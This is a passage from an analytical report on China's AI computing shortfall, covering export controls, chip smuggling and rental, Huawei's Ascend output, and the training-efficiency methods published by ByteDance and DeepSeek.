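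The world's leading chip designers had supplied about 20 million H100-equivalents in total, so China's share was about 14%. If all the rest counts as American, the United States has six times as much as China. Counting only the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China raises the ratio to ten. The research firm Bernstein put China's 2025 computing power at 14% of America's, a ratio of seven, according to UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese news report. The highest ratio is 80,000 Hours' figure of 16. At 15x growth a year, ratios of six and 16 correspond to lags of eight and 12 months.

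### Imports that both governments restrict

The United States began restricting AI chip sales to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were nearly as fast at arithmetic as the restricted chips but had slower connections to one another. Chinese customers bought nearly 240,000 of them before Washington banned them a year later. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed, but its high memory bandwidth made it well suited to running trained models. China bought almost 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, according to ChinaTalk, and they make up about half of the computing power it has acquired legally.

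The United States then loosened its export controls. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs them, began to consider applications to sell the H200 to China case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exports to China could not exceed half of what American customers bought, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia still could not sell its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to China.

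This time Beijing held up the shipments. By November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, while several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said shipments had stopped.

An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong were equivalent to 600,000 H100s, about two-thirds of what Huawei will probably make this year. Part of China's shortage is therefore its own government's choice. Beijing wants to depend less on American technology, and according to a report relayed by UDN, vice-premier Ding Xuexiang called companies that refuse domestic chips traitors. In effect, the government is giving up Nvidia chips now so that Chinese engineers gain experience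 with Huawei's.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Smugglers buy chips through front companies outside China and resell them inside it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that 530,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, based on chips missing from legitimate supply chains, or 700,000, based on the number and size of dealers in China. Its combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

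The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Public allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, half of them from one case in which American prosecutors accuse people working for the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists catch about a quarter of the trade, but does not rule out 10% or 80%. Customs records offer another clue, as China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

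Renting advanced chips was easier, because a rule from October 2023 barred exporting them to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China but did not state whether that covered renting out time on them (National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026)). Chinese companies rented heavily, mostly in Southeast Asia. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* reported an October 2026 forecast by the Institute for Progress that rented capacity would make up 24% of China's total by the end of that year and 31% by the end of 2027.

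BIS moved to close this route on 16 November 2026. Its new rule requires chip suppliers to get a licence if they know that a data centre will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 H100s, compared with the million or so that China rents. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, and chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need one unless the buyer is American (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)).

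If BIS refused every licence, China would lose 24% to 36% of its computing power, depending on the estimate. By the formula, that would add five to nine weeks to its lag. The actual delay would probably be longer, because the rented chips include the best ones Chinese companies can use. ChinaTalk doubts that these chips suit large training runs, because signals take time to travel from China. That objection is weak, because during training the chips exchange data with one another and hardly at all with the engineers.

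### Why Huawei cannot make more chips

Huawei has trouble getting both the logic dies and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that an AI chip combines. Logic dies are the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and HBM consists of stacked DRAM.

Huawei's logic dies come mainly from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, so it uses older ones and exposes each wafer several times to print fine features. Its best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin, according to Epoch AI. SMIC's process also produces more defective chips. A large die is more likely to contain a defect, which is probably why Huawei shrank its dies from about 665 square millimetres in the Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, to about 400 in the new Ascend 950.

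SMIC could make more dies than Huawei can use. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated in September 2025 that making millions of Ascend dies would take at most 20,000 wafers a month, and that SMIC's advanced lines would have capacity for 60,000 a month in 2026.

Memory is the tighter limit. The United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024. Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks by then, but that stock is running out. CXMT, the memory maker that received the process stolen from Samsung, is only beginning to produce HBM in volume, and the smaller XMC makes about a tenth as much. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, and uses the memory available to estimate how many of each model it will make. The last column converts Epoch AI's unit counts to H100-equivalents, at about 0.77 for a 910C and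 0.5 for either version of the 950.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Half of the chips thus have no HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading prompts, because that stage of answering a request needs a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory. For training, the more useful total is the 490,000 H100-equivalents that come with HBM, about three-quarters of which use foreign memory.

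### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Estimates of the gap use different assumptions but are close to one another.

| Source | Huawei's output in 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Under 4%, at most 6% | Nvidia |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | About 0.5% | Nvidia |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 4%, on generous assumptions | Nvidia |
| Institute for Progress | 1% to 2% | All US production |

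The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that Huawei's share would fall to 2% in 2027, even assuming two million Huawei chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. The Hudson Institute's estimate appears in a paper it published.

In Epoch AI's central case, Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia and each does about a seventh as much arithmetic, so Huawei's total computing output is about 25 times smaller. By the formula, a 25-fold gap in yearly output is equivalent to a 14-month lag. China's actual lag is shorter, partly because it also uses American chips.

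Memory supply will account for less of the gap between Huawei and Nvidia over time. If Huawei relied on Chinese HBM alone, Nvidia would produce nearly 200 times as much computing power in 2026, because it has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Chinese memory makers to reduce the first factor to 11 and Nvidia's better chips to raise the second to 9, which would halve the overall gap to about 100 times. Even an optimistic expansion through 2030 would give Huawei 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

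Huawei acknowledged at its annual conference in September 2026 that demand for its AI chips exceeds supply, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). It has raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, Inc. Russia reported. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, told investors that Chinese chips were only two years behind and that their only real problem was production capacity, according to UDN. Epoch AI estimates the lag at three to four years and considers Huawei's software a problem too.

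### How 384 weak chips outrun 72 strong ones

Chips that share a model exchange partial results at every step, so they need fast links between them. Nvidia connects 72 of its Blackwell chips in one rack, the NVL72, so that each can send 0.9 terabytes a second to the others. Traffic leaving the rack moves at about a ninth of that speed, so engineers try to keep closely connected parts of a model inside one rack.

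A rack of 72 Ascend 910Cs would have less than a third of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's NVL72. Matching the NVL72 would take about 235 of Huawei's chips, and on an ordinary network many of them would spend their time waiting for data. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, extends the fast network to 384 chips in 16 racks, with copper cables inside each rack and optical links between racks. Any chip can send data to any other at 0.4 terabytes a second, even when all of them send at once.

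The table compares the two systems using chip specifications, mostly from Epoch AI and ChinaTalk, multiplied by the number of chips. The electricity figures are SemiAnalysis estimates from April 2025.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.77 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| H100-equivalents in total | 295 | 180 | 1.6 |
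| HBM capacity | 49 terabytes | 14 terabytes | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,230 terabytes/s | 576 terabytes/s | 2.1 |
| Link speed, all chips together | 154 terabytes/s | 65 terabytes/s | 2.4 |
| Electricity | 560 kilowatts | 145 kilowatts | 3.9 |
| HBM per H100-equivalent | 167 gigabytes | 77 gigabytes | 2.2 |
| Electricity per H100-equivalent | 1.9 kilowatts | 0.8 kilowatts | 2.4 |

The CloudMatrix is stronger than the NVL72 on every system-wide total. It also has more bandwidth between chips per unit of computing power, so with good software its chips need not wait longer for one another than the NVL72's do.

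The extra electricity is affordable. At an assumed price of six cents a kilowatt-hour, it costs about $570 a year per H100-equivalent, while one Huawei chip costs around $20,000. The cost of failures is harder to estimate, but a machine with five times as many chips and thousands of optical parts has more components that can fail.

The larger drawback is memory use. For the same computing power, a CloudMatrix uses more than twice as much HBM as Nvidia's rack, and HBM is Huawei's scarcest component. Some of the extra capacity is useful, since more of a model fits into fast memory, but each system takes 384 chips out of a fixed supply. All the 910Cs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would fill about 1,100 CloudMatrix systems with a combined 330,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.4% of Nvidia's output for the year. Better links between the chips let a training run use more of their peak speed, but they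 don't add chips or raise that peak. According to TrendForce, the Council on Foreign Relations also judged in its report that Huawei was unlikely to build such systems in large numbers.

Huawei's next machines are much larger. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, will link 8,192 chips, and the Atlas 960, due a year later, will link 15,488. An Atlas 950 would have about as much computing power as 4,100 H100s, or 23 Blackwell racks. But Huawei cannot connect thousands of chips at full speed, so it arranges them in layers, with 64 chips to a rack, 16 racks to a pod and eight pods to a system. Nearby chips communicate quickly, while distant chips share links that other traffic may be using. Epoch AI points out that Huawei has not published the measurements needed to tell how well this works.

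The design suits mixture-of-experts models better than some others because they can spread their sub-networks across many chips and exchange very small messages. If programmers can't keep heavy data traffic local, the extra chips will mostly sit idle waiting for data. Nvidia could also build networks this large, but it has less need to because each of its chips does more computation.

### Models trained on Huawei's chips

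Huawei has trained its own large models on Ascend chips. Its researchers described one, Pangu Ultra, in April 2025. It has 135 billion parameters, and they trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. At six operations per parameter per token, training would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly half of what GPT-4 took.

Huawei followed a month later with Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, which it trained on about 6,000 chips. Its engineers reported raising utilisation from 18.9% to 30.0%, mostly by cutting the time that chips spent exchanging data and by managing memory better. That is a 1.6x gain, equal to about two months of progress at the leaders' pace. Perfect engineering could add at most another 3.3x, by raising utilisation from 30% to 100%.

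Other developers have made smaller or vaguer claims. The speech-recognition company iFlytek, which built a cluster of 10,000 Ascend chips with Huawei in 2023, has said that it trained its Spark X1 reasoning model entirely on Chinese hardware. In January 2026 Zhipu AI made the same claim about GLM-Image, an image generator far smaller than a frontier language model. In July 2025 an anonymous group, HonestAGI, alleged that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen, which Huawei denied.

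The best-known attempt by an outside company to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips failed. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use the chips to train R2, the planned successor to its R1 reasoning model. DeepSeek had persistent technical problems and could not complete a successful training run, even with a team of Huawei engineers at its office. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference (running the finished model). The problems delayed a launch planned for May. People in the industry told the newspaper that Chinese chips were unstable and had slower links between chips and inferior software.

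Huawei's CANN software does the job of Nvidia's CUDA, the layer between a programmer's code and the chip. Nvidia has spent years fixing faults that the most demanding AI companies found in CUDA, and it designs new chips around their needs. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could help Huawei in the same way, and that the shortage of Nvidia chips gives them a strong reason to, but that this has barely begun. DeepSeek's failure with Huawei's chips also shows that expertise can be specific to one kind of hardware, because its engineers were among the best in the world at using Nvidia chips efficiently.

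DeepSeek's work with Huawei has since gone better, at least for inference. Their engineers worked together before DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, and Huawei's systems could run the model from the day of its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models (The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*). That is half of Epoch AI's estimate of the chip's total 2026 production.

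In September 2026, the leading Chinese developers still trained their models largely on Nvidia chips. A study published that autumn found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest they were trained on Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China (The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*).

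Huawei's output would be enough for a few very large training runs. At 30% utilisation for 90 days, a run the size of GPT-5's, estimated at 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, would need about 37,000 Ascend 910Cs, or 97 CloudMatrix systems. One the size of Grok 4's would need about 280,000, two-thirds of the year's 910Cs. But most of a company's chips go to experiments and serving customers, so a shortage affects those first. A failed run also sets a company back further when it has few chips to repeat it on.

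### Testing the claim that stolen chip designs are of little use

Toner warns that stolen chip designs are "of limited utility" without leading-edge factories. Huawei's recent history is a fair test of this warning, because the company had its own designs and, for a time, access to a foreign factory.

Heim wrote in 2025 that TSMC made about three million logic dies that reached Huawei through another Chinese company, and he estimated that they were equivalent to about a million H100s. Epoch AI identifies the intermediary as Sophgo, which has denied doing business with Huawei, and estimates that the wafers cost about $500 million. A 910B uses one of these dies and a 910C uses two. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, which would need 1.9 million dies, so TSMC's dies could in principle have supplied all of them. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies together with Samsung and SK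 hynix memory.

Toner is right that the ability to manufacture chips matters more than the designs. Huawei was able to build hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents from its designs once it had the dies and memory, and its output will depend on SMIC and CXMT as its stocks of those parts run out.

Her condition is too strict in one respect, because a thief needs a factory that can make the stolen design, but not necessarily the best factory in the world. TSMC made these dies on a 7-nanometre process that was about six years old, and SMIC can make chips of that class. SMIC couldn't use a design drawn for TSMC's 3-nanometre lines without redesigning it.

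A stolen design might also help Huawei get more computing power from the silicon it has. Nvidia's B300, the strongest Blackwell chip, does 6.75 times as many low-precision operations a second as the Ascend 950. Its logic dies have about twice the area and its transistors are at most twice as dense, which together explain a factor of about four. The remaining factor of at least 1.6 comes from differences such as the design of the arithmetic units, clock speed and power, and some of it also depends on the factory. If a stolen design recovered that whole factor of 1.6, Huawei would get more arithmetic from each gigabyte of scarce memory, a gain worth about two months of the leaders' progress.

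The TPU documents that Linwei Ding copied contain this kind of knowledge, and Huawei would have been far better placed to use them than his three-person company. Two months is still much less than the 14 months that Huawei's output gap represents.

Stolen plans for chipmaking machines would address China's underlying problem, but they are difficult to use. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Heim pointed to thefts from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, and said that blueprints were not enough without the technicians' tacit knowledge. Analysts cited by UDN think China needs at least ten years, and perhaps 50, to match today's machines.

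Memory offers the best evidence that stolen hardware know-how can eventually increase the number of chips. Korean authorities say that the leak of Samsung's process helped China develop HBM. CXMT and XMC will supply enough HBM for about 240,000 of Huawei's chips this year, most of it from CXMT. If the authorities are right, a process stolen in 2016 is adding to China's computing power ten years later, after CXMT spent those years learning to run a factory.

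## Training software built without theft: ByteDance's MegaScale and DeepSeek-V3

When Linwei Ding pitched his cluster software to investors in November 2023, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, had been running a cluster of more than 10,000 chips since at least September. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that kept that cluster busy and credits many of its building blocks to published research, much of it American. In December 2024 DeepSeek, a far smaller Chinese company, explained how it trained its V3 model on export-limited chips with slow links. Nobody has measured what the documents Ding copied from Google were worth, but both companies published measurements of software that does similar work.

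### How a large run loses time

ByteDance's engineers divide a model across GPUs in several ways at once. Some GPUs share the arithmetic of a single layer, others handle successive layers, and copies of the whole arrangement work on different text. One slow GPU delays all the others, and one failure can stop the run. Utilisation therefore depends on both how fast the run goes, as a share of the chips' peak speed, and how much of the time it is running. Published figures usually cover only the speed.

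Every machine sends regular messages to a central program, which uses them to detect failures. If a machine stops sending messages or logs an error, the program pauses the run, has every machine test itself, replaces those that fail and restarts from the last saved copy of the model. Saving a copy takes a few seconds because each GPU only writes its part to the machine's ordinary memory, and a background process moves it to permanent storage later. Restarting also requires connecting the GPUs to one another, which took 17 minutes for 2,048 GPUs with Megatron-LM, the free Nvidia software ByteDance started from. ByteDance's engineers cut this to under five seconds.

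A defective GPU can freeze while exchanging data with other GPUs and produce no error message, leaving thousands of healthy ones waiting until they time out. ByteDance programmed each GPU to record what it was doing when its wait timed out. A frozen GPU cannot write a record, so the engineers look for the GPU whose record is missing.

Slow machines were harder to find because runs with identical settings reached different speeds, although tests of individual GPUs showed nothing wrong. The engineers timed the main steps on every GPU during real training and found that about 0.5% of the machines were much slower than the rest. Some took about 10% longer to do the same calculation. In other runs the speed dropped gradually, and the engineers traced this to operations in the code, such as the irregular clearing of unused memory, that made GPUs drift out of step.

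The network caused two more problems. Switches choose a path for each stream of data by a fixed rule, which can send several heavy streams down the same cable. ByteDance gave the shared cables twice the capacity of those leading to the machines, placed machines that exchange the most data under the same switch, and combined two existing methods of controlling congestion. Some connections also dropped for a few seconds at a time, long enough for the software to time out and stop the run. The engineers lengthened the time limit and tightened the quality checks on cables and network cards.

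One MegaScale production run lasted several weeks on more than 10,000 GPUs and restarted over 100 times. The software found and fixed more than 90% of the faults automatically. Detecting a failure and testing the machines took less than ten minutes on average, and the run regained its lost progress within another 15. Overall, it spent over 90% of its time training.

### A third faster than the free software

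*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) reported training at 52% of peak speed on 3,072 GPUs. ByteDance ran both Megatron-LM and MegaScale on the same cluster, with a model of 175 billion parameters.

| GPUs | Megatron-LM | MegaScale | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 48.7% | 59.1% | 1.21x |
| 6,144 | 47.8% | 57.3% | 1.19x |
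| 8,192 | 43.3% | 54.9% | 1.26x |
| 12,288 | 41.2% | 55.2% | 1.34x |

MegaScale's advantage mostly grows with the size of the cluster, because more GPUs spend more time exchanging data and MegaScale does much of that exchange while the GPUs are computing. In a test on 256 GPUs, ByteDance added its improvements one by one and raised utilisation from 47.7% to 65.3%, a gain of 17.6 percentage points. Overlapping data exchange with arithmetic added 6.2 points. Changes to the model's design and to the method of updating its weights, all taken from earlier published work, added 8.6. The rest came from faster routines and removing wasteful code.

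Almost half of the gain on 256 GPUs therefore comes from algorithmic changes, and that part counts in full only if the changed model learns as much per operation as the original. Jiang and colleagues tested this on a much smaller model, with 13 billion parameters, and found that it did. They also compared MegaScale with a version of Megatron-LM that was several months old, so 1.34x may overstate its lead over the free software of early 2024.

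The leaders' effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so a 1.34x multiplier equals between five and six weeks of growth. The owner of 12,288 GPUs would need about 4,200 more for the same gain, or rather more, since Megatron-LM's utilisation falls as a cluster grows. A competent follower could have gained this much by stealing MegaScale before ByteDance published it, but only until its own engineers had solved the same problems. After February 2024 a thief would have gained only the code and the time needed to write it.

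### Why a beginner has more to gain

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports training failures in unusual detail for a public paper. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 16,000 H100s and counted 466 interruptions in 54 days, or one every 2.8 hours. It had planned 47 of them, for example to upgrade software. Meta attributes 268 of the other 419 to GPUs and their memory, 54 to software bugs and 35 to network switches and cables. Six came from silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error.

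Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, and automation handled everything else. Training continued for more than 90% of the time, so the average interruption must have stopped it for less than 17 minutes. While running, it reached 38% to 43% of peak speed. ByteDance's higher figure of 55% comes from an older type of GPU and a smaller model, so the two figures do not show whose engineers were better.

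Failures became less frequent with experience. The table combines Meta's count with figures from two papers. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) covers earlier runs, and *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers two later ByteDance models. The BLOOM row includes only GPU failures, while the Llama 3 and ByteDance rows include some planned restarts.

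| Run | GPUs | Interruptions | Per 1,000 GPUs per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, an open model | 384 | 1 to 2 a week | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Meta's OPT | 992 | Over 40 in two weeks | 2.9 |
| Meta's Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 466 in 54 days | 0.5 |
| ByteDance, conventional model | 9,600 | 175 in three months | 0.2 |
| ByteDance, mixture-of-experts model | 9,600 | 125 in one month | 0.4 |

Meta's failure rate per GPU fell more than fivefold between OPT and Llama 3. If the Llama 3 cluster had failed as often per GPU as OPT's, it would have stopped about every half hour.

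The compute lost to a failure also depends on how quickly a team recovers. Meta's run trained for about 2.5 hours between interruptions. Wan and colleagues say that diagnosing a fault and restarting usually takes from several hours to several days. If a beginner with the same cluster lost three hours each time, it would train for 45% of the time. Reaching Meta's 90% would double its effective compute, which is worth three months. If the beginner lost 12 hours each time, it would train for 17% of the time, and reaching 90% would multiply its effective compute by about five, which is worth about seven months.

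A beginner that rarely saves its work could do even worse. If it saved a copy after every 12 hours of training and failures struck at random, on average every 2.5 hours, it would have less than a 1% chance of reaching the next save without a failure. Completing those 12 hours of training would take about 12 days, even if restarting took no time.

Stolen systems know-how would help a beginner less than that suggests, because the most valuable lessons are also the simplest and most public. They include saving progress often, keeping spare machines ready and testing a machine before returning it to the run. A small team learns them quickly on a small cluster. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training an open model on 480 GPUs, with hardware problems almost every week. The team kept four spare machines beside the 60 in use, and after each failure it swapped one in and restarted from the latest saved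 copy. Stolen know-how would be most useful to a company that acquired tens of thousands of chips without ever having run a few hundred. China's big internet companies are not in that position, because they have operated large clusters for years.

### How DeepSeek made up for slower links

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Within a machine, each H800 exchanges data at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explain how the company reduced the arithmetic the model needed and the time the chips spent waiting.

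The largest reduction in arithmetic came from the mixture-of-experts design. In most layers, V3 sends each token to eight of 256 specialised sub-networks, plus one that every token uses. Training therefore takes about 250 billion operations a token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token.

Such a design wastes chips if the model sends most tokens to the same few sub-networks. DeepSeek therefore adds a small correction to the scores that determine which sub-networks process each token. After every training step, the software lowers the correction for overloaded sub-networks and raises it for underused ones. Earlier designs usually penalised imbalance in the training objective, which can make the model worse.

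V3 also compresses the data stored for attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier parts of a text. A model normally stores two sets of numbers for every token it has processed. V3 stores one short summary and reconstructs what it needs from that, using 70 kilobytes a token compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. The saving matters most when people use the model, since the stored data grows with the length of the conversation.

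DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Nvidia's chips can in theory multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast, but the rounding errors add up. In one of DeepSeek's tests, the H800's limited precision in adding products caused errors of nearly 2%. The engineers gave each small group of numbers its own scale, so that one extreme value could not distort the rest, and moved the running totals to more precise circuits after every 128 products. On two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. Nvidia had supported 8-bit training for some time, but according to Zhao and colleagues, no large open model had used it before V3.

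The slow links remained a problem, because every token must travel to the GPUs that hold its chosen sub-networks. DeepSeek limits each token to sub-networks on at most four machines. The token crosses the network once for each machine, and the links inside the machine, which are about four times faster, then pass it on. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, feeds batches through the model from both ends at once, so that the GPUs can exchange data for one batch while they calculate another. Without this overlap, exchanging data would have taken about as long as the arithmetic, so overlapping the two completely could have made training up to twice as fast, saving about three months.

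The method leaves 15% less of each H800 for arithmetic, because DeepSeek reserves 20 of the chip's 132 processing blocks for moving data. The training run reached 43.7% of peak speed, slightly above Meta's figure for Llama 3. However, DeepSeek measures this against the chip's 16-bit peak, and V3 does most of its work in the faster 8-bit format, so the comparison with Llama 3 overstates DeepSeek's efficiency.

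DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design did more to help DeepSeek catch up than to put it ahead. *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024) recounts that a guest on the podcast had disclosed that GPT-4 was also a mixture of experts. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, more than two years before DeepSeek released V3. DeepSeek's version may well be better, but the general idea gave it an advantage over Meta, not OpenAI.

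### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek reports that V3's training took 2.788 million GPU-hours. Pre-training took 2.664 million of these, or 54 days on the whole cluster. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total cost is $5.576 million.

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that its published cost figure covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and test runs on designs, methods and data. To test 8-bit arithmetic alone, DeepSeek trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each. The figure is based on a rental price, so it also leaves out salaries and the full cost of owning the cluster. At $30,000 a chip, the 2,048 GPUs would cost about $61 million to buy, 11 times the published figure.

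The figure is still useful for comparing one run with another. Meta's 54 days on 16,384 GPUs come to 21 million GPU-hours, at least 7.6 times as many as V3 took, and in DeepSeek's own tests V3 did better than Llama 3.1 405B. V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1, when some of these methods were more widely known, but a few months of ordinary progress would explain only a small part of the difference.

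A company that starts from DeepSeek's published design avoids the omitted costs, because it doesn't have to pay for the experiments that rejected the alternatives. A thief would have sought the same benefit, which has been available to everyone since December 2024, including DeepSeek's American competitors.

Despite its good software, DeepSeek was still short of chips. It designed its network for up to 16,384 GPUs but installed just over 2,000, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to "policy and regulatory constraints". A full network would have held eight times as many chips, a gap of about nine months at the leaders' pace. The small cluster did reduce DeepSeek's need for the kind of recovery software that ByteDance had to build. At Llama 3's failure rate, 2,048 GPUs would stop about once a day, compared with nearly nine times for a full network.

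### What the two companies have published since

Both companies have since gone further. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) reports up to 1.88 times the utilisation of Megatron-LM for a mixture-of-experts model with 352 billion parameters, on 1,440 GPUs. That would be worth almost three months, twice as much as the original MegaScale. Mixture-of-experts models have to send more data between chips, so good software can save more time. *MegaScale-Omni* (2026) extends this work to models trained on several kinds of data, such as text and images.

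ByteDance's newer recovery system, described by Wan and colleagues, kept a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs training for up to 97% of the time. When the software cannot tell which machine is at fault, it removes a group of about eight, even though usually only one or two are broken. Leaving six or seven healthy machines idle wastes less computing time than making thousands wait for an exact diagnosis. Raising the share of time spent training from 90% to 97% saves only about ten days, and there is almost no room to raise it further.

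Silent data corruption remains unsolved. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that it happened every week or two during Gemini training. ByteDance found that Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches only 70% of the chips responsible, and once needed more than eight hours of testing to find the faulty machines.

DeepSeek has released working code as well as papers. DeepEP handles the exchange of tokens between sub-networks, DeepGEMM does the 8-bit arithmetic, and 3FS is a file system for training clusters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adds MegaMoE, which merges the arithmetic and data exchange of a mixture-of-experts layer into one continuous operation. It runs models 1.5 to 1.73 times faster than strong alternatives. DeepSeek tested the method on Nvidia and Huawei chips and released the Nvidia version.

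The same report includes a rule for chip designers that one gigabyte a second of link speed is enough for every 6.1 trillion operations a second in this type of layer. By that rule, a Huawei Ascend 910C needs roughly 125 gigabytes a second, and Huawei's CloudMatrix provides about 400. This agrees with the evidence that Huawei's main shortage is of chips and memory, not links.

V4's larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, which took about 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as V3 and about a seventh of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. DeepSeek judges that the model trails the frontier by three to six months in reasoning. The company was still publishing details of its infrastructure in September 2026, when *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) described its system of sandboxes,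 the isolated environments in which models practise acting as agents.

### What remains secret

The general design of a good training system is no longer a secret, and stealing one today would gain a thief much less than in 2022. The papers mostly leave out the work of fitting a system to one model and one cluster. In the ByteDance runs that Wan and colleagues describe, engineers started with a basic version of the training code and kept improving it while the models trained. Utilisation rose by a factor of 1.25 during the conventional model's run and 1.58 during the mixture-of-experts run. The second gain is larger than MegaScale's original lead over Megatron-LM, and a thief who copied the code on the first day would have missed it.

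The leading developers' private systems may also be well ahead of anything published. Shawn Wang, one of the podcast's hosts, told Schneider and Hauser that outsiders know less and less about what the big American developers do. He expected the infrastructure for the largest models to be "very proprietary" and to consist of "hard-won expertise" in managing clusters, and gave the data centre that Microsoft built for OpenAI as an example. He doubted that anyone could steal much of that expertise without also stealing the infrastructure, which would make the most valuable systems know-how the hardest to steal.

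Higher utilisation could give American companies only a limited lead. If they reached 70% of peak speed where DeepSeek reports 44%, they would get 1.6 times as much computation from the same peak capacity, worth about two months. Much of that gain would probably come from better chips and faster links, which a stolen file would not supply.

The measurements from ByteDance, Meta and DeepSeek stop at about 16,000 GPUs, but by 2025 xAI had a cluster of 100,000. At Llama 3's failure rate, a run on all 100,000 would last about 25 minutes between interruptions, and if each interruption lost 17 minutes, the run would waste 40% of its time. Companies that train at this scale must have found better ways to keep going when machines fail. Google has published some of its methods, and the unpublished ones could save a follower several months. Only a follower with a cluster of similar size could use them,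 and the American limits on renting chips abroad, announced in November 2026, will make such clusters harder for Chinese companies to get.

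## How long an algorithmic secret lasts: OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

The skill of running 100,000 chips is hard to steal without having the chips. But a better training method may fit in a sentence and work on whatever cluster the thief already has. If such methods are valuable enough, a country could steal them to make up for a shortage of chips.

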